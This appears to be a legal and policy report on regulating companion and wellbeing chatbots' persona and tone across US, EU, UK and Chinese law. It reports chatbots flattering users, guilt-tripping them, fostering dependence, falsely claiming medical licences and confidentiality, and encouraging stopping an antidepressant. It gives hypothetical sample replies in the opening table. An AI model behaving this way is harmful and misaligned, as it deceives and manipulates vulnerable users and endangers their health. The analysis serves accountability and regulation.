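| After a quarrel with a friend: "You handled that perfectly. You're the wisest person I know." | Probably prohibited as flattery | Depends on whether the praise is out of proportion | Prohibited if designed to build attachment or prolong use | Prohibited if part of a system meant to reinforce behaviour or prolong use |
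| When the user says goodnight: "Already? I get so lonely without you." | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| "Come back tomorrow and tell me how you feel. I'm always here." | Arguably implies a personal relationship | Probably encourages reliance | Probably prompts a return for emotional support | Probably allowed |
| About stopping sertraline: "You know yourself better than anyone. If you feel ready, trust that." | Arguably sycophancy | Arguably an attempt to treat | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

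The easiest case to prosecute is a chatbot that tries to make a user feel guilty for saying goodnight. The user's goodnight is visible in the transcript, and an official can recognise the guilt-tripping in the reply without medical knowledge or having to decide what counts as flattery. Laws in Washington and Oregon both describe this behaviour almost exactly.

Praise is much harder to judge. "You handled that perfectly" might be deserved, and Washington's rule depends on what the praise was designed to do. A transcript alone can't prove that, so the state would want the system prompt, the training instructions, and any internal tests showing that praise kept teenagers talking longer. New York does not require proof of purpose, but it does not define flattery or sycophancy. Its attorney general can issue rules, and will probably need to so that companies know how much encouragement a chatbot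 may give a struggling teenager.

Sycophancy is difficult to prove from a single conversation, such as the one containing the sertraline reply, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. An investigator could ask Robin the same question twice, once neutrally and once as a user who hopes to stop taking sertraline. If Robin advises caution to the neutral user and encourages the hopeful one, the two transcripts are good evidence that it changed its answer to please the user. New York could use a tone-accuracy test like this to enforce its law, even though the law does not require companies to run one.

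Even a clear example may not prove a breach, because California, Washington and Oregon require reasonable measures to prevent the listed behaviour. An operator could answer that the message was a rare failure of a good system. Investigators could counter this defence by saying goodnight to Robin from 200 test accounts. If Robin tried to make the user feel guilty 2% of the time, the investigators would have about a 98% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 2% from one conversation. Finding four such replies in 200 would also give a rough idea of how often real teenagers receive them.

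New York's stricter wording prohibits providing design features that generate the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. An operator could still argue that one stray sentence is not a design feature. Connecticut, as Tobey and colleagues explain, prohibits offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. A single transcript could be strong evidence in Connecticut because it would show that capability.

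The user's age also has to be proved. Oregon's duties apply if the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor, and a message about tomorrow's maths homework could help show this. Washington's apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed to minors.

Colorado has done the most to explain what reasonable measures might involve. According to Tobey and colleagues, its draft rules would have the attorney general consider whether effective safeguards were available and how well the company tested and monitored its chatbot, fixed problems and kept records. Under these rules, a company that had never tested how Robin responds when a user says goodbye would be in a weak position, even if investigators had only a few bad transcripts.

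## What have enforcement cases and lawsuits said about persona and tone?

No US regulator or court appears to have penalised a company for a chatbot's tone alone. Most of the statutes that mention flattery or guilt-tripping take effect in 2027, so regulators and injured users have relied on much older consumer protection, medical licensing and product liability laws. Their complaints describe manipulative chatbots in detail, but courts have hardly begun to test those claims.

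### BetterHelp and Cerebral

The FTC's best-known cases against mental health apps were about data. BetterHelp sells online counselling by human therapists. In 2023 the FTC accused it of giving Facebook and other advertising companies users' email addresses and information from a mental health questionnaire, after promising to keep them private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2024 the FTC accused Cerebral, which offered therapy and prescriptions online, of sharing the details of nearly 3.2 million people and making subscriptions hard to cancel. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million and to stop using health information for most advertising.

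Users of both services talked to human clinicians, so the FTC had no chatbot persona or tone to examine. Neither settlement required the company to check whether users got sound advice. Italy's action against the maker of Replika also relied on data protection law.

The BetterHelp case still has some bearing on chatbots, because the FTC objected to a reassuring promise that turned out to be false. Chatbots now make similar promises. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" character that told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The FTC could in principle treat this as deceptive too. But Character.AI could answer that a fictional character made the promise up, whereas BetterHelp wrote its own promises.

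### The FTC's questions to chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they make and test companion chatbots. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had 45 days to respond (PPC Land, *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*).

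Several of the FTC's questions concerned persona. *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, lists questions about how the companies develop and approve characters, make money from engagement, and test for harm before and after release. The agency asked partly because it was concerned that a friend-like tone may lead children and teenagers to trust a chatbot with sensitive information, as Truță (2025) reports in *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*.

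The FTC's announcement focused on children and teenagers, so a company could probably answer in full without saying whether its chatbot gives worse medical advice to a sad adult. As of late 2026, the agency does not appear to have published findings from the inquiry or brought an enforcement case based on it. It normally keeps individual companies' answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the seven companies test a character's manner.

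### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist called Emilie

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania asked a state court to stop Character.AI from practising medicine without a licence. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), its investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, described on the site as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time.

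The state alleges that Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, the character replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed that it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered in Britain as a psychiatrist. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave a licence number, which the state says is not valid. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

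Pennsylvania relies on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence from practising medicine or offering to. A court can issue an injunction under this law even if nobody has been hurt, so the state doesn't need to prove that Emilie gave bad advice or that anyone believed it. None of the conduct the state describes involves flattery, a wrong diagnosis or an unsafe treatment.

This makes the case simpler to prove, but a win would establish very little about tone. The false claim to a licence would still have been a problem if Emilie's answers had been careful, accurate and dull. If a character with no title had warmly encouraged the investigator to stop taking an antidepressant, the state would have had to argue that the advice itself amounted to practising medicine, which is much harder.

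Character Technologies says its characters are fictional and meant for roleplay, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that a user who knows an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument would be strong against a fraud claim, which usually depends on someone having been misled. It is weaker against a licensing claim, because Pennsylvania does not have to show that anyone was injured.

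The company's stronger argument may be that the investigator was taking part in a roleplay. The description cast him as Emilie's patient, and a model playing a psychiatrist will naturally invent a medical school. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) identifies the main issue as whether a character can cross from roleplay into conduct regulated as medicine. The licence number helps the state because a patient who asks whether a doctor is licensed in Pennsylvania is asking about the real world, and staying in character in answer to that question is more dangerous than doing so earlier in the roleplay.

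*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a similar problem at other companies. A reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA gave characters lists of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all supplied false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. But the reporter sometimes had to write the doctor's description, so the user supplied part of the persona in those cases. A company could block false licence numbers more easily than it could judge every doctor character in advance.

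Governor Josh Shapiro's administration asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It also set up a 12-member task force and a form for reporting chatbots that pose as professionals. Pennsylvania found Emilie through its own search, whereas licensing boards in California have relied heavily on complaints.

Lopopolo reported that the court had postponed the case and that Character.AI had until 1 September to respond. The court does not appear to have ruled on the injunction. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits but generally does not stop a state from enforcing its safety and licensing laws, so Pennsylvania can probably still seek its order.

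### Texas and Kentucky

On 18 August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Character.AI and of Meta AI Studio, which lets people build their own AI characters. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) describes possible deceptive trade practices and misleading marketing of the platforms as mental health tools. *Meta, Character.AI Accused of Misleading Kids With AI Tools 'Disguised as Therapy'* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Texas also sent the companies civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information.

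Paxton came closer than Pennsylvania to treating a chatbot's style as deceptive in itself. MLex's *Meta, Character.AI probed by Texas over AI-generated mental health services* (2025) quotes him: "By posing as sources of emotional support, AI platforms can mislead vulnerable users". He argues that these users may believe they are getting legitimate mental health care. On this view, a chatbot could mislead people through its manner even if it never mentioned a qualification.

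A court might not treat an offer of emotional support as a claim to provide clinical care, since friends and novels offer such support too and nobody takes them to be making that claim. Paxton also made more conventional complaints. Texas Scorecard reports that he accused the platforms of coming across as professional tools without the necessary credentials, and of promising confidentiality while logging conversations and using them for targeted advertising. Texas could win on either of those points without asking a judge to rule on warmth. Lopopolo still described the matter as an investigation in July 2026, and Texas does not appear to have sued either company over it.

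Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders in a complaint dated 8 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), he alleges that the company marketed the service as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content, self-harm material and "psychological manipulation", and that it collected children's data without their parents' consent.

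In the Kentucky case, Coleman alleges that some characters called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. He also says that others imitated characters from children's programmes such as *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, as part of his argument that the company built the platform to entice children. A young child may trust a cartoon character more than a psychiatrist, even if the character doesn't claim to be licensed.

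Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. A court could award $20 million if it counted 10,000 conversations as separate violations, but only $2,000 if it treated them as one unlawful practice. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" for its financial trouble, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). None of the lawsuits had produced a judgment on the company's characters, and the company also cited operational problems, so the lawsuits alone may not explain its closure.

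Character.AI's bankruptcy exposed a weakness in voluntary safeguards. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that nothing compels a buyer to keep such limits. Illinois and other states had been investigating the company since a 2024 wrongful death suit. They say they identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations, but they have not published findings about the characters' manner.

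The states have since concentrated on privacy. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale of users' conversations, and that a $10 million bid put no privacy limits on the buyer. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set the auction for 1 December and a court hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. A character that promised to keep secrets may have gathered some of the data for sale. As with BetterHelp, the regulators have a clear legal objection to what happens to the data, but a much less developed one to the persona and tone that encouraged people to provide it.

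### Nine states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, which doesn't pose as a therapist by default. Florida sued in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety while selling a harmful product.

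The eight states say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. They cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and make them dependent. They also object to a more general claim that the product is "trustworthy and reliable".

In these suits, the states have to show that OpenAI told the public its product was safe when it wasn't, and the chatbot's tone is evidence for that claim. They don't have to show that flattery itself is unlawful. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, which could help the states, though the company disclosed the problem and withdrew the model quickly. OpenAI can also argue that words like "trustworthy" are ordinary sales talk, too vague for a court to treat as a factual promise.

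A successful case over OpenAI's safety claims would also leave the company to choose between making its models less sycophantic and making fewer promises about them. Only a court order that dealt with the models themselves would rule out the second option.

These claims against OpenAI have not yet gone to trial. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned Florida's case to the state courts in September. The judge ruled only on which court would hear the case, not on whether OpenAI had misled anyone.

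### Raine v. OpenAI and agreeable design

Private plaintiffs have challenged tone most directly. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, after whom California named Adam's Law. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes their claim that ChatGPT "positioned itself as the only confidant who understood Adam". They allege that it isolated him from his family as he described his mental health problems, and they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

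The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness. In California, a jury can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. For the second test, the jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible.

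Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, a law firm's commentary, lists the features the parents object to: "heightened sycophancy" that mirrors and affirms the user's emotions, prompts that keep the conversation going, and round-the-clock availability that could replace human contact. The parents say OpenAI knew these features would endanger vulnerable users but released GPT-4o anyway because emotional reliance was good for business. They note that the company's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after the launch.

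This theory treats an agreeable tone as a dangerous design feature, roughly like a badly placed fuel tank in a car. The plaintiffs need to identify the feature, propose a safer alternative and connect the feature to the injury. The alternative is now the easiest part, because the prompt experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues are good evidence that a safer design is possible. But the experiments used models from 2026, and OpenAI could fairly ask whether a better prompt would have worked on the model that Adam used.

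Causation is much harder to prove. ChatGPT's tone, the content of its replies, its memory and its constant availability all affected Adam at once, as did the rest of his life. Nobody can know how the same months would have gone with a plainer chatbot, so the jury would have to judge from his messages whether ChatGPT's agreeable manner made a difference, perhaps with help from experiments on other people.

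OpenAI denies responsibility. According to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*, the company called the death a tragedy in its answer to the court and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, it is a serious reply to the claim that OpenAI failed to warn him, but a weaker reply to the claim about ChatGPT's design. A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still behave between those messages as if it alone understood the user. The referrals would also show that the system had repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

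### Similar suits and the rulings so far

Many others have sued since the Raines did. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that also represents the Raines, makes the same design and warning claims over another death in its *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim of negligent undertaking, under which someone who volunteers to help another person must do so with reasonable care. That rule could fit a chatbot that takes on the role of carer, because the persona would help to show what the company had undertaken to do. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

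Two other cases concern mistakes that an agreeable tone might make worse. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who alleges ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, "often couched with spiritual guidance". He says he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries.

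Of these cases, the pastor's suit comes closest to the problem the Oxford researchers measured. He complains of wrong medical facts delivered in a voice he had particular reason to trust. But the wrong facts alone might be enough for him to win. He would need to prove that the spiritual tone mattered only if OpenAI argued that a reasonable person would have ignored the advice.

Judges have so far dealt mostly with procedure. On 3 February 2026, the California Superior Court grouped Raine with other suits so that one judge could manage them (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI had objected to a parallel case in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT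 provoked murder-suicide*). Seeborg also declined to pause the federal case, because the state case would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept a man's account blocked after his former girlfriend said he would use it to plan violence against her. The judge restricted his access but did not change the chatbot's persona or tone.

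The most substantial ruling came in an earlier case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, where a federal judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's free speech defence at that stage. The ruling means only that those claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true. As of late 2026, no court appears to have found that a chatbot's intimacy was a defect.

### Four legal theories

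The chatbot cases rest on four main theories, and some use more than one.

| Theory | Main cases | What the claimant has to show | Part played by persona or tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False credentials | Texas investigation; Kentucky v. Character Technologies | The company misled people about who was advising them | Persona is central; a caring tone may add to the deception |
| Unlicensed practice | Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies | Someone practised medicine, or offered to, without a licence | Persona is central; tone hardly matters |
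| Misleading safety claims | Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | The product was less safe than the company said | Sycophancy is evidence of danger and motive |
| Defective design | Raine v. OpenAI and similar suits | An unsafe design contributed to an injury | Agreeable behaviour is one of several alleged defects |

None of these cases was based on tone alone, and only the design suits challenge it directly. The sertraline reply from the earlier example shows how much these cases leave uncovered. The reply claims no credentials, so the first theory fails, and a state would struggle to call one encouraging message the practice of medicine. If the maker had advertised reliable health advice, an attorney general could use the reply as evidence, but would want many similar replies. The user could bring a design claim only after stopping the medicine and being harmed.

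If that happened, a tone-accuracy test of the chatbot would give the user's lawyers much better evidence than a single transcript. But they would need the exact model and system prompt the user had talked to. Companies often replace both, so the lawyers would have to ask the court early to order the company to preserve them.

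## How do the EU, the UK and China treat persona and tone?

China has gone furthest in regulating how chatbots talk. Since July 2026 it has prohibited companion services from pandering to users of any age in ways that make them dependent. The EU bans harmful manipulation by AI and requires chatbots to identify themselves as software. The UK regulator's guidance for mental health products is based on medical device law. In all three, a wellbeing chatbot could still give bad medication advice to a cheerful adult without clearly breaking a rule on flattery or manipulation.

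### When a wellbeing chatbot is a medical device in the EU

Like US law, EU law starts from the maker's purpose for a product. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor, predict, treat or alleviate a disease, and if it does more than store, pass on or look up information. *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), covers these rules because they apply in Northern Ireland. A chatbot that composes its own replies easily meets the second condition, so whether it is a device usually depends on its maker's purpose.

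Under the EU's Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must approve products in Class IIa or higher before they are sold. The MHRA expects almost all mental health software that counts as a device to be in Class IIa or higher under the EU rules.

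Stopping an antidepressant is a treatment decision. If the maker of Robin, the hypothetical chatbot from earlier sections, intended it to help people with depression decide whether to stop, Robin would be at least Class IIa. A regulator could argue for a higher class because a relapse can be serious or even fatal. Robin's tone would not affect its class, although a reassuring tone could make a dangerous answer more persuasive.

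*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Verhees, Kather and Gilbert, 2025) argues that language models providing therapy-like functions should be regulated as medical devices. This would cover a "wellness coach" that runs therapy sessions without calling them therapy. The approach is harder to apply to a general assistant, which might act like a therapist in one conversation and fix a spreadsheet in the next.

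### Which AI Act duties apply in December 2026

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, applies to chatbots whether or not they are medical devices. Its requirements take effect at different times, and EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the most demanding ones.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
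| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell users they are dealing with AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is in use | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI medical devices that need outside approval | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

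The Act requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI by the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. It does not require the chatbot to repeat the notice, so a user who has talked to Robin every night for a year may have seen it only once. New York, by contrast, requires companion chatbots to repeat their notice during long conversations.

The Act defines emotion recognition as covering only software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Robin would probably count if it concluded from a trembling voice that a caller was sad, but it would not if it drew the same conclusion from the typed words "I can't face another week". Most wellbeing chatbots work mainly through text, so they can adapt their tone to a user's mood without triggering these rules. The Illinois ban on letting AI detect clients' emotions is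 not limited to biometric data, though it binds only licensed professionals.

An employer that gave staff a voice-based wellbeing app would have to be more careful, because the Act bans inferring emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. A general wish to improve morale would be hard to justify as a medical reason.

The postponed duties are the ones that matter most for accuracy. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage foreseeable risks, arrange human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A notified body could reasonably ask whether a therapy chatbot's accuracy figures still hold when its tone is warm and the patient is upset. The Act does not specifically require makers to test this, and they can't breach the general accuracy duty until 2028.

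### Would a warm but inaccurate chatbot break the manipulation ban?

Article 5 of the Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. A regulator would have to show several things to apply this ban to the careless sertraline reply from the earlier example.

The technique is the hardest part to prove. A warm tone is not subliminal, because the user can see it, and an error is not necessarily a deceptive technique. A company that asked for a friendly voice and got more errors as a side effect would have a good defence. That defence would be weaker if internal tests had shown that the chatbot told people what they wanted to hear, and the company had kept the setting because those users renewed their subscriptions. Under the Act's recitals, a company need not intend to cause harm, but the technique must still be manipulative or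 deceptive.

The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The sertraline reply leaves out the risk of relapse and the advice to see a prescriber, which are what the user most needs to know. A regulator could make a reasonable case that the reply meets this condition.

The user must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is hard to prove for sycophancy, because a sycophantic chatbot encourages people to do what they already want to do. Someone hoping to stop sertraline, for example, might have stopped anyway. A tone-accuracy test can prove that warmth changes the chatbot's answer, but the regulator would need a trial that follows real users to prove that the answer changes the user's decision.

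Finally, there must be significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, so the regulator wouldn't have to wait for someone to be injured. A return of severe depression would probably qualify, while a day of dizziness would not.

One bad reply would therefore probably not break the ban, because it is weak evidence of a manipulative technique. The case would be much stronger if there were a documented pattern of such replies that the company knew about and kept for profit. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

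A related ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The regulator would still have to prove exploitation, distorted behaviour and harm, but not a manipulative technique. Disability here includes long-term mental impairments, so chronic depression could qualify. A few weeks of loneliness after a break-up probably would not, even though it might make someone just as eager for reassurance.

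Under the recitals of the EU AI Act, the ban on manipulation does not cover psychological treatment that follows the law and medical standards. For example, a therapy chatbot that encourages a patient with a phobia to face what they fear is trying to change the patient's behaviour, but this is not the kind of manipulation the Act bans.

### Italy's action against Replika

In February 2023, two years before the manipulation ban applied, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) ordered the US company Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy of its companion chatbot, Replika. Luka promoted Replika as a virtual friend that could improve people's emotional wellbeing. The Garante was worried that an app that influenced people's moods could increase the risks to children and emotionally fragile users. It also found that Replika had no real age checks.

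The persona was central to that concern, but the legal grounds were about data. The authority suspended the block in June 2023 on condition that Luka made changes. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine after finding that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had published an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective age verification. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

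None of those findings depended on what Replika said. Luka could in principle have addressed all of them with a lawful basis, a better notice and an age check, and kept the same affectionate character. But data protection law let the Garante act quickly, before anyone had proved an injury, and cut off the data that an intimate chatbot needs to work.

In early 2023 Luka also removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many users were distressed that a companion they were attached to had suddenly turned cold. Luka later restored the feature for existing users. A regulator that orders a company to change a chatbot's character would have to consider how to protect people already attached to the old character.

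### The UK's two tests

In Great Britain, medical device law still follows older EU directives. The MHRA asks whether a digital mental health product has a medical purpose and whether its functions are enough to make it a medical device.

A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task and targets clinical conditions or symptoms. The examples of treatment tasks include "AI therapist", so a chatbot with this persona partly meets the test. Even the phrase "low mood" can count as targeting a clinical condition if the maker implies that the product is for people whose symptoms a doctor could diagnose as depression. Evidence of this can include advertising, use in the National Health Service (NHS), or a standard depression questionnaire that lets people continue using the app whatever their score.

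The questionnaire point gives makers of wellbeing apps a reason to turn away people with severe scores. Turning them away might protect them from an untested product, or send them to a general assistant that never asks for a score.

In the UK, the MHRA also suggests checking how typical users understand a product and monitoring how they use it after it goes on sale. In one example, a company's website says an app is for wellbeing, but doctors regularly recommend it to patients with moderate depression. The company must either treat the app as a medical device or remove any suggestion that it is for mental health conditions and make sure clinicians don't recommend it. A disclaimer therefore protects a British maker less than the wellness exemption might suggest. The guidance has no worked example of a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

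The other test is functionality. A fixed sign-up form has low functionality, while a generative chatbot that asks for the same details in a welcoming and compassionate way has high functionality. An "AI coach / companion / therapist" that replies compassionately and gives personal advice also ranks as high. The AI processing raises the ranking, so a rude chatbot would rank the same. But the examples present a compassionate manner as normal for such products, without any discussion of whether it could distort the advice.

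Great Britain is much more lenient than the EU with chatbots that count as medical devices. Software that provides a direct diagnosis is in Class IIa, but software that only treats people is usually in Class I, and its maker can certify it without outside approval. The same treatment-only chatbot would need a notified body's approval in Northern Ireland, where EU device rules apply. App stores often treat the UK as a single market, so in practice a maker that sells through them has to satisfy both sets of rules.

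HSJ (2026), a health service journal, reported that regulatory leaders had raised concerns about draft device rules. The rules would put chatbots for severe mental health problems in the same risk category as walking sticks and let companies certify their own chatbots.

### What the UK has proposed in 2026

An independent commission set up by the regulator reported on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it recommended staged authorisation, in which a new AI model would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if it performed safely. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers and a public way to look up safety problems with particular devices.

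HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the commission was concerned about the number of AI products that makers place in Class I, which leaves regulators knowing little about the risks. The commission suggested that some of these products need more oversight before release than registration alone, and it favoured fines for companies that break the rules. These are only recommendations, and the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) notes that a cross-government response will follow.

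Research for the commission found that accuracy was the public's top priority for AI in healthcare. The finding came from workshops with 78 people, so it doesn't show how they would weigh accuracy against kindness when they were upset.

Some smaller projects could examine tone more directly. MHRA (2026) announced £2 million from the charity Wellcome for work on digital mental health, including a sandbox, a supervised setting where companies and the regulator can test ways of managing AI risks. The MHRA is also helping to write a British standard on clinical evidence, which will cover control groups, safety and engagement. A good standard would treat high engagement with caution, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them. The MHRA has also added examples involving AI therapy chatbots to its advice to manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents.

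In January 2026, the MHRA published advice for the public on choosing mental health apps. NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies* lists five checks, starting with what the product claims to do and who it is for. The advice includes a warning that these tools do not replace professional care. People can check a claim on an app store page but have no practical way to check whether a friendly answer has left something out.

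### China regulates the style itself

China's rules cover AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Five government bodies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation. They do not cover customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education or research, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction.

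These rules apply whether or not a product has a medical purpose, so a maker can't avoid them by calling Robin a wellness product. But a chatbot that gives equally bad medical advice in a flat, impersonal voice could count as a question-answering service and fall outside the rules.

One provision prohibits excessively catering to users in ways that make them emotionally dependent or addicted and damage their real relationships. Another prohibits psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their interests. Providers must also be able to warn users about dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. They may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their minds or make them addicted. These protections all apply to adults, whereas the American laws on flattery mostly protect minors.

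The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), listed misleading information among the forbidden ways of leading users into unreasonable decisions. The final text mentions only psychological manipulation "and similar" methods, which makes the rule on falsehood less explicit. It also adds a ban on excessive catering, which strengthens the rule on flattery.

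### Distress, human takeover and reminders

The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly planned suicide or self-harm, so companies would have needed trained staff at all hours. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the draft could be a significant burden on companies. The final measures dropped the takeover requirement.

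Providers must now intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user's life is clearly in danger. They must ask for these contacts when users register. This could save lives, but it might also stop people from confiding in the chatbot. Most of the young users in RAND's American survey had kept these conversations secret.

When a user has extreme mood swings but is not in immediate danger, China's measures require the service to promptly produce calming content and encourage the person to seek help. This in effect requires a soothing tone, which is reasonable as crisis care, but the measures do not require the service to check that a calming reply is also correct.

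Users must know that they are dealing with AI, and those who show signs of excessive dependence must get a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up. The service must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as required only for dependent users, but the full text of the rules applies it to everyone. Like the American reminders, the two-hour reminder misses people who chat briefly every day.

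A provider must also stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and it may not prolong the conversation to keep them from leaving. Robin's guilt-tripping answer to "goodnight" in the earlier example would probably break this rule whatever the user's age.

### Assessment at launch

Providers must carry out a safety assessment and report to the provincial internet regulator when they launch a service or add relevant functions. They must do so again when new technology significantly changes the service, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the assessment exists. This is closer to premarket control than anything the US requires of an ordinary companion app.

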